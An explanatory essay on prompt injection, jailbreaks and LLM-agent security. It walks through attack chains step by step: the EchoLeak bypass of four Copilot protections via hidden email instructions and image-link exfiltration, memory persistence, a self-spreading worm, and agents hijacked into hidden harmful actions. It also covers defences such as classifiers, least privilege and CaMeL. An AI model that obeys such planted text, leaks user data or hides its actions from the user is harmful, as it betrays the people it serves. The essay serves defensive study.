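Prompt injection can provide this foothold because a language model reads instructions and data in one stream. Before each answer, the surrounding software joins the system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved documents into a single sequence of tokens. The software can label the documents as untrusted, but the labels are also tokens, and training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the labelled text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces SQL injection to a similar root cause, in which a database treats an attacker's data as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending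 the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

The foothold is useful because the model's tools often run with the user's privileges. An outsider who can't open a company's files may still get the company's assistant to open them. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. Suppose an office print service can read every file, and an employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll file asks the service to print it. If the service checks only its own permissions, it prints the file. A language model is especially easy to trick this way, because anyone who can get text into its input can make a request, and the model can't reliably identify who made it.

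### An email assistant

Suppose Maria uses an assistant that can read her mail, open any file she can open, and send messages from her account. An outsider wants a salary file on her company's shared drive, so he sends her an email with a hidden request for the assistant to send him the file. When Maria asks for a summary of her new mail, the assistant reads the email, finds the file, sends it to the outsider, and gives Maria a normal-looking summary.

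This is a chain like the ones through a company network, and the same requires-and-provides description fits it:

| Stage | Requires | Provides | Missing permission that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Maria's address, and an assistant that reads mail from strangers | Hostile text in the model's input | Reading mail from outside the company |
| Manipulation | Hostile text in the input, and a model that obeys it | Control of the assistant's next actions | None |
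| Reading the file | Control of the assistant, and its access to the file | The file's contents in the model's input | Opening files that the task doesn't need |
| Sending the file | The contents, and a way to send them out | A copy of the file for the outsider | Sending to outside addresses without Maria's approval |

Removing any one of the three permissions stops the leak, no matter how the outsider words the email or how many he sends. No comparable change stops the manipulation itself. A better-trained model obeys hostile text less often, but the outsider can keep sending new versions.

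The three permissions match the conditions for data theft that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the system reads text from strangers, can see private data, and can send that data out. But Maria probably wants all three. If her job is to answer customers, an assistant that can't read mail from strangers is little use to her. Removing only the ability to send is less disruptive, but it protects only against leaks. The outsider could still make the assistant delete a file or leave an important message out of the summary.

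It can also be hard to tell whether an assistant has a way to send data out.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's work email and files. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, it couldn't send email on its own, so it seemed to lack the last permission in the table. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security nevertheless found a way for an outsider to extract confidential data from it by sending one email. The flaw, named EchoLeak, has the record CVE-2025-32711. The researchers had to get past these protections in turn:

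1. **The injection filter.** A classifier checked incoming text for instructions aimed at Copilot. The researchers worded their email as a request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and obeyed it, placing confidential data inside a web address in its answer.
2. **The link filter.** Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The data would now leave if the employee clicked on the link.
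3. **The need for a click.** The researchers made Copilot present the address as an image. The program displaying the answer fetches images automatically.
4. **The list of approved sites.** That program would load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and it carried the data to the researchers' server.

The Teams service was a second confused deputy, because it used its approved status to fetch an address that the employee's own program would have blocked. The first two protections were meant to recognise dangerous text, but both missed a variation. The list of approved sites did restrict permissions, but it allowed more than it appeared to.

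Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, so unlike with WinRAR, attackers had no unpatched machines to look for. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

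According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content, which blocks one route for leaking data. Microsoft also reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Because this restriction removes a permission, it should also help against leak routes that nobody has found yet.

Similar flaws came before and after. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that researchers found in Copilot in February 2024. That attack also began with an email and hid data from the user's inbox in a link, but the user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. In 2025, researchers showed that an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out data from a connected Gmail account, an attack called ShadowLeak. The request left from the service's machines, so a company monitoring its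 own network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks like EchoLeak have outgrown the name "prompt injection" and now resemble malware. They call them "promptware", and adapt Lockheed Martin's kill chain into seven stages. The last column counts how many of the 36 cases they list, from February 2023 to January 2026, include each stage:

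| Stage | What it gives the attacker | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text in the model's input, through prompt injection | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Actions that safeguards or developers forbid, through jailbreaking | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Knowledge of the files, tools and data within the model's reach | 1 |
| Persistence | Hostile text that survives into later sessions | 17 |
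| Command and control | A way to send the compromised system new instructions | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Access to other agents, programs or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Stolen data, payments, running code or other harm | 36 |

Reconnaissance comes third instead of first because the attacker does it from inside, using the injected text to make the model examine what it can reach. Most attacks skip this stage because the attacker already knows which product they are targeting. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers can also merge stages or run several at once.

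Jailbreaking is an imperfect match for privilege escalation, because it can make a model use its tools in forbidden ways but doesn't add permissions to those tools. An attacker may not need to jailbreak Maria's assistant, since opening files and sending messages are its normal work. Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access can be enough in such cases.

Hostile text can persist in two ways. In the weaker form, it stays in an email, document or calendar invitation and takes effect whenever the system retrieves it. In the stronger form, the attacker gets it into the assistant's saved memory, which the software adds to every later conversation. Researchers demonstrated this on ChatGPT in September 2024. A month later, a related demonstration planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching new instructions from a web page, which also gave the researchers command and control.

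Hostile text can spread between LLM systems if one reads what another writes. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) that targets email assistants. It made an assistant include the hostile text in outgoing messages, where the recipients' assistants could read it.

Such a worm keeps spreading only if assistants obey it often enough. Suppose each compromised assistant sends the text to 20 others. If 2% of them obey, each compromised assistant compromises 0.4 more on average, and the worm soon dies out. If 10% obey, each compromises two more. Starting from one assistant, the tenth round then adds about 1,000. Better training can therefore stop an outbreak even if it can't protect every assistant.

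The list doesn't separate demonstrations from attacks on real victims. The clearest real loss was in November 2024, when someone manipulated an AI agent called Freysa into transferring $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. This attack involved initial access, privilege escalation and an action on the objective. It wasn't an ordinary theft, because Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try this. The examples for the other four stages are researchers' demonstrations, many of them on commercial products, which show that the stages are possible but not that criminals use them. Some real attacks may have gone unnoticed, though, because a leak like EchoLeak gives the victim little to report.

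### A competition to hijack AI agents

An assistant's settings show its permissions, but finding out how often its model follows instructions in hostile text takes experiments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for emails, web pages, code and other material that an AI agent would read during an ordinary task. In nearly all scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action, and usually the agent's final answer also had to hide this from the user.

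The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need 34 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 600 against Opus 4.5.

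However, some attempts were more likely to succeed than others. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but they beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of them. The average success rate of attacks on a model is therefore a poor guide to how safe the model is in any one task.

Requiring attackers to hide the harmful action also lowered the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, which gives the 8.5% success rate. An attacker who only wants a file and doesn't care whether the user finds out would succeed about twice as often.

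Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model often worked on the others too. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, and none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can therefore reuse much of the same work.

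More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

They regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, whereas the outsider who writes to Maria has to guess what her assistant can do. But an assistant that handles thousands of outside messages a day gives attackers many chances to succeed, even at a 0.5% success rate.

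The results also come from 2025 models, most of them tested with extended reasoning switched off. Gemini 3 Pro, which Dziemian and colleagues added for the transfer tests, was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's authors include employees of several companies whose models were tested, though participants saw only anonymous model names.

An earlier competition suggests that attacks succeed more often through untrusted documents than through the chat window. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models, with over 62,000 successes. Attacks through third-party material succeeded 27.1% of the time, while attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time. Only 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, so these two rates can't cover every attempt and aren't comparable with the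 2026 figures.

### Flaws in the software around the model

An attacker doesn't need to manipulate a model if the software around it has an ordinary flaw. In May 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers were targeting the programs that connect leading models to data and tools. It said they had made no breakthrough in getting past the models' core protections.

One such program is LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to models from several providers. A gateway typically holds access keys for all these providers, so it is a more valuable target than any single application. In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM and several other software projects. The group planted a program that stole cloud keys and other credentials from the systems where affected organisations built their software.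 It then worked with ransomware and extortion gangs to profit from the stolen credentials.

In a different case, an attacker exploited CVE-2026-40217, a flaw in LiteLLM itself. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that the attacker used keys with restricted rights to gain full administrator access. This was traditional privilege escalation and required no jailbreak.

Tools for building agents can have equally ordinary flaws. Langflow, an open-source program for assembling agents from ready-made parts, had a flaw (CVE-2025-3248) that let anyone who could connect to its server run code there without logging in. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025.

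Attackers also look for connectors. Many of these use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to files, databases and other tools. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that by the end of January, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic it describes. An exposed server might let an outsider read source code, copy a database or run commands. In the email example, an attacker could reach Maria's files through the assistant's connector if it were exposed, without sending her an email.

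Agents can also bring hostile code in through add-ons. OpenClaw is an agent with wide access to the computer it runs on, and people can extend it with packages called skills. In early 2026, attackers distributed packages that posed as skills but contained hidden malicious code. OpenClaw now has every skill in its public marketplace scanned automatically, although GTIG warns that malicious skills are hard to tell from legitimate ones.

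Real attackers have achieved persistence through an AI tool in this more conventional way. OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* describes a suspected North Korean group that broke into cryptocurrency companies and changed the settings of Claude Code, the coding agent, so that it downloaded a backdoor whenever someone opened it. RomCom used the Windows startup folder for much the same purpose, and neither group had to manipulate a model.

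### Stealing paid access to models

Some attackers want to use the model itself. According to Help Net Security, GTIG considers the cost of leading models and powerful computers one of the main barriers to attackers' use of AI. Attackers can avoid this cost by using someone else's account, which security companies call LLMjacking.

The bills can grow quickly. Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Mandiant found fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access. These are the worst cases among companies that called in investigators, so we can't infer from them what a typical theft costs.

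The attackers often resell the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, a service that sold unlimited use of supposedly leading models for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. GTIG believes Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or almost $2 a call. Covering that bill would take over 16,000 monthly Jet Night subscriptions, so the price had little to do with what customers' use might cost.

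Such thefts can happen faster than people can respond. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before rate limits slowed the traffic. CrowdStrike also sees attackers run up bills simply to hurt the victim, which amounts to a "denial-of-wallet" attack.

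The attackers usually get in with stolen credentials, often ones that a developer accidentally published. One group collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to trigger the owners' alerts. These requests are the test step of the find-and-exploit cycle.

A Mandiant case shows how stolen computing can lead to stolen data as well. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes its stages:

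1. The attacker took a GitHub access token that a developer had exposed by mistake, and used it to enter the company's Google Cloud account.
2. There they switched on Google's Gemini Enterprise service and installed LiteLLM and an AI agent, which they made reachable from the internet.
3. They created an account of their own with editing rights, so that they could return.
4. They searched the company's database for more keys and passwords, and found where it stored them.
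5. They connected an AI system to the company's own data.
6. They requested a larger allowance of graphics processors and kept several powerful machines running at the company's expense.

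## Limiting repeated attacks on LLM systems

Developers of LLM systems can rarely remove an underlying weakness with a patch, so they also try to make attacks slower, more expensive and less rewarding.

### Retraining on discovered attacks

In adversarial training, a developer collects attacks that work and trains the model to respond properly to them. OpenAI does this for the agent in its Atlas browser, which views web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that needs little human effort:

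1. An attacking language model proposes a piece of hostile text, for instance an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on that text and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model revises the text and tries again, several times over, before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the attacking model more likely to repeat what worked.
5. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that still succeed.

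Here the defender runs the adaptive attack cycle. OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's private reasoning. Its attacking model found strategies that human testers had missed, and some of its attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

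OpenAI had given all Atlas users a retrained agent by December 2025. Its announcement doesn't include success rates from before and after the retraining, so it is hard to judge how much it helped.

A patch can add a length check that covers every possible input, but training adjusts the model only until it handles the examples correctly. The developer has to hope that the same adjustments cover wordings nobody has tried. In the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, the adjustments mostly didn't cover them. Similarly, in earlier work on image classifiers, training made models meaningfully more robust only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it changed, and then only against the kinds of attack they generated. OpenAI's loop is closer to this approach than training on a fixed list would be.

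A developer may have to close most families of attacks to slow an attacker much. Suppose that successful attacks fall into 1,000 equally common families, and that training closes every family the developer finds. Closing 500 families only doubles the length of the attacker's search, while closing 900 makes it ten times as long and closing 990 makes it 100 times as long. Real families aren't equally common, and a developer will probably find the common ones first, so early training should help more than in this example. But training may close only part of a family, which would make it help less.

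Retraining can also make an agent less useful. If it is trained to ignore instructions in documents, it may ignore the ones its user wanted it to follow, such as the set-up steps on a manufacturer's website.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. The attacker then needs an input that gets past the filter and still makes the main model give a useful answer.

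Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without safety training writes many examples of both allowed and blocked questions and answers. Software then translates and rewords them, rewriting some in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training examples.

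The examples are used to train two filters. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold.

Anthropic's two best-known results come from different versions of this system. The first is that none of the 183 active participants in a two-month bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, despite spending an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

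A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. People had not yet tried to jailbreak this version when the paper came out.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

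One apparent success in the earlier programme came from a programming mistake in the ordinary software around the output filter. The filter worked, but the mistake let users receive up to 128 more tokens after it flagged an answer.

### The 2026 successor

Attackers learned to split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in disguised language that means little without the question. Two attacks of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. A filter that pushes attackers to use such disguises can therefore make the answers they get worse, even when it fails to block them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) worried that the gap between the two results suggests somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

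Anthropic's new system evaluates the answer together with the question, which makes disguised language easier to recognise. It does this in two stages to save money. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate language model. The final decision combines both scores. A false alarm from the probe uses a little extra computing but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so Anthropic can set the probe to flag traffic on weak evidence.

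Human testers attacked four versions. A "serious jailbreak" here answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Queries by testers | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
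| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the new system uses less compute. If the old system here had about the same overhead as the one with 23.7%, the new one adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

Cunningham and colleagues' new system had a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for their own version of the old system. They compare the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger.

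The evidence on robustness is promising but thin. The testers found one serious jailbreak in the new system, in 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours. At the old system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The jailbreak took 30 hours to find and didn't get answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of work and automated tools.

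### An automated search for $330

In February 2026, AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an attack that relies only on whether a filter blocked each input. AISI reports that the attack worked against Constitutional Classifiers, apparently the older generation, after 660,000 queries costing about $330. The answers scored 25.5% on average for harmful technical detail, up from zero, and 68% with some further prompting. A similar attack on OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 took 800,000 queries and cost about $210. Both attacks produced jailbreaks that also worked on questions AISI hadn't used to find them.

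The $330 does not include developing the method, which accounts for most of the real cost. AISI spent months on it and has withheld parts of it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Once someone has a working version, though, each new search costs only a few hundred dollars, so a developer who blocks one resulting jailbreak sets the attacker back by only that amount.

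### Who pays for a stricter filter

Making a filter stricter blocks more legitimate requests. This matters most in cybersecurity, where testers and attackers make similar requests. Anthropic divides cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing known flaws. In between are dual-use requests, which either testers or attackers might make. Anthropic aims to block the riskier dual-use requests, including penetration testing and exploit development, until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. It also blocks a large fraction of the less risky ones as a safety margin, which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

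Weissman's four testers would therefore get little help from Fable 5 with much of their work, while an attacker with a less restricted model would get more.

### Limits on repetition

AISI concludes that developers should look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each request separately. A search that takes 660,000 queries is easy to spot if someone looks at the queries together.

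AISI ran its attack from accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that ordinary accounts would probably have been closed after repeated flags. Suppose that half of the 660,000 queries are blocked, and that the company closes an account after 100 blocked requests. The attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, they would cost $16,500, or 50 times as much as the queries. The company can limit the attack further if it notices that thousands of accounts are sending variations of the same text.

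This is only a calculation, because AISI's experiment had no bans and so didn't measure how well they work against someone with many accounts. The thefts of paid access suggest that attackers can make enough requests. One of Jet Night's suppliers made over 500,000 calls in under eight hours at a single victim's expense, close to the number AISI needed. But those calls were presumably ordinary customer requests, and the same number of blocked requests might have attracted attention much sooner.

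Limits on queries don't apply to a model that the attacker has downloaded. The attacker can search for attacks on that copy, then try them on the protected system, where each attempt is risky. Whether this works depends on how well attacks transfer. In the competition on hijacking agents, attacks developed on a weak model rarely worked on strong ones, so a downloaded copy of a weak model may not help much. A copy of the protected model would help a lot, so a developer who relies on bans has to keep both the model and its filters from being stolen.

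Account limits also don't affect someone who plants instructions on a web page and waits, since that attacker may never send the system a query. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend other defences here, such as restricting which sources the system reads. Monitoring can still help. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their injections, so an agent's failed attempts to use a tool may reveal an attack early. An attacker who buys the same assistant and practises on their own account would leave fewer of these traces.

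Withholding feedback also slows the search for a working attack. In Anthropic's public test, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Real attackers would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. But it is hard to hide whether a filter has blocked a request, and AISI's attack needed only that feedback.

### Bounties and quick repairs

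A bounty pays people to report jailbreaks instead of using or selling them. It also buys search effort cheaply. Anthropic's first programme paid $95,000 for roughly 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, and the public test paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour. These averages are low because most participants got nothing. Anthropic later offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards.

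These programmes attract people who are willing to report what they find, so the developer may never learn of a jailbreak that is worth more to a criminal than the bounty.

A repair to a hosted model reaches every customer at once, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did. Anthropic argues that it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger its filters, investigate them, and update the filters when it finds a weakness. It didn't change the filters during the public test, so the test provides no evidence of how well this works. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 is a reason for caution. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI still expected to find similar ones.

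Developers also have to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a jailbreak. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic described it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic has since restored access to Fable 5 and proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, hoping that companies and governments will describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

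A jailbreak's score can fall without any repair. Suppose a jailbreak had made a model find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when nothing else could find it. That jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

### Least privilege and human approval

The defences described so far make an attacker less likely to gain control of the model. Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, reduces what an attacker can do with that control.

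David C recommends concentrating on safeguards of this kind that run in ordinary software, where the model's mistakes can't change them. He repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Maria's assistant couldn't open the salary file after reading the outsider's email, because the outsider can't open it. He could still make the assistant write Maria a misleading summary, but he could have sent her a misleading email anyway.

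The rule makes a customer service assistant much less useful. Once the assistant reads a customer's question about an order, it can no longer look up the order unless the company gives it a narrow tool that retrieves only that customer's orders.

Atlas leaves some of these choices to the user. Fortune (2025) describes a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user aware and in control on sensitive sites. OpenAI recommends logged out mode whenever a task doesn't need an account. It also recommends giving specific instructions, because a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox makes it easier for hostile text to influence the agent.

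OpenAI's agents ask for approval before some actions with serious consequences, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. This protects the user only if the request is accurate. If the model writes the request, an attacker who controls the model also controls what the user sees, so ordinary software should display the actual recipient and attachment. People also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. If Maria approves 40 messages a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, she sees a hostile one about once every 250 working days.

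### CaMeL

A stricter approach is to settle the agent's actions before it reads anything an outsider wrote. David C names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions written in code. Suppose Maria asks for the latest sales report to be sent to the address in Ben's last email:

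1. **Planning.** The first model sees Maria's request and a list of the available tools, but none of her emails or files. It writes a short program: find Ben's last email, extract the address, find the sales report, send it to that address.
2. **Running the program.** The interpreter carries out these steps, and only these.
3. **Reading untrusted text.** To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second model. This model has no tools. It can only return a value of the type the program asked for, in this case an email address.
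4. **Labelling.** The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels.
5. **Checking.** Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The address came from an email, so the policy might allow the report to go there only if that person already has access to it. Otherwise the interpreter refuses or asks Maria.

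Suppose the email contains a hidden request for the salary file. The second model may follow the request, but it cannot open files, and the program has no step that opens one. The worst the model can do is return the wrong address, which the policy then checks.

The guarantee is that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan and data can't go anywhere the policy forbids, however the attacker words the email. A filter that misses one attack in 10,000 will eventually fail against someone who keeps trying, but repeated attempts don't improve an attacker's chances against this guarantee. It does depend on the interpreter having no flaws and on the policy being good. It also doesn't cover whether the second model's answers are true, so if Maria asks for a summary of an email, hostile text can still distort the summary.

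CaMeL can't do tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the next step. Maria can't ask it to do whatever is on the list her manager sent, because the planning model would have to read the list first. Exploring an unfamiliar website is difficult for the same reason, since the buttons an agent needs depend on what is on the page. The planning model may also write a program that fails because the data differs from what the program was written to handle. Under a strict policy, Maria also has to answer more approval requests, and she may start approving them without reading them.

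Nasr and colleagues did not test designs that plan first, for related reasons, so CaMeL's absence from their list of broken defences isn't evidence that it withstood their attacks. However, CaMeL's guarantee rests on how it works, so it needs such evidence less than a filter does.

### The arithmetic of layers

Most companies combine several defences. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss

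0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. An attacker then needs 1,000 tries on average instead of ten. That is a large improvement for the price of two more filters, but it depends on two assumptions that often fail.

The first is that the filters fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of attacks, perhaps those in some rare language, get past all three filters every time. If each filter also misses about 5.3% of the other attacks, it still misses 10% overall. But about 5% of attacks now get past all three, 50 times as many as before, and almost all of them are of that one kind. An attacker who discovers which kind it is can get through on every try.

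The other assumption is that the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt worked. Suppose the system reveals which filter blocked an attempt, and the attacker can keep the part of the input that beat the first filter while working on the second. Each filter then takes ten tries on average, so the three together take 30. A fuzzer benefits in the same way when a program checks four bytes one at a time.

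| Defence | Average tries to get through |
|---|---|
| One filter that misses 10% | 10 |
| Three independent filters, no feedback from each | 1,000 |
| Three independent filters, beaten one at a time | 30 |
| Three filters with a shared 5% weakness | 20 |

AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers defeated each layer separately. The automated search worked only on getting past the filter, and a basic jailbreak a person had found overcame the main model's own refusals. EchoLeak likewise bypassed four protections one after another.

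Sharma and colleagues tested layers of defence on a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter therefore let through a quarter of the attacks that got past the input filter. They don't report how the output filter performed alone, so we can't tell whether the two filters shared weaknesses.

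Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers and found that the scores of two language-model filters were more alike than those of a probe and a language model. Combining the probe with the better language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and used less compute. Filters that use different information therefore seem to make more independent mistakes. However, these were recorded attacks that weren't designed to beat this combination. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking similar filters didn't stop attackers who could adapt, though they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

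CaMeL adds a layer of defense that doesn't rely on a language model: a policy check in ordinary code that compares a recipient with a list. Wording that deceives a model has no effect on this code, so the check and the model are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully prevented the way SQL injection can, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

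OpenAI also considers prompt injection, like scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expects that finding attacks early and retraining models quickly will keep making attacks harder.

CaMeL doesn't refute either of them, because its second model is as easy to deceive as any other. The design limits the consequences of deception rather than preventing it. Prompt injection remains unsolved in the sense that nobody has shown how to build a model that never obeys the wrong text. But for tasks whose steps are known in advance, a strict design can already stop a deceived model from sending Maria's salary file to a stranger.

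The remaining disagreement is about how much of what people want from agents is possible within such limits. The selling point of OpenAI's browser agent is that it can do almost anything its user can do on the web, and OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult. For an agent like that, hardening the model and asking for approval may be the best available protection. But David C writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

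He bases his warning on the history of SQL injection. Websites adopted databases long before most developers protected them, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer methods became the default only after a decade of breaches. Those methods could remove the flaw. Companies that now connect language models to so many systems may face a similar wave of breaches without an equivalent fix, so it is more important to decide what each model can access before connecting it.
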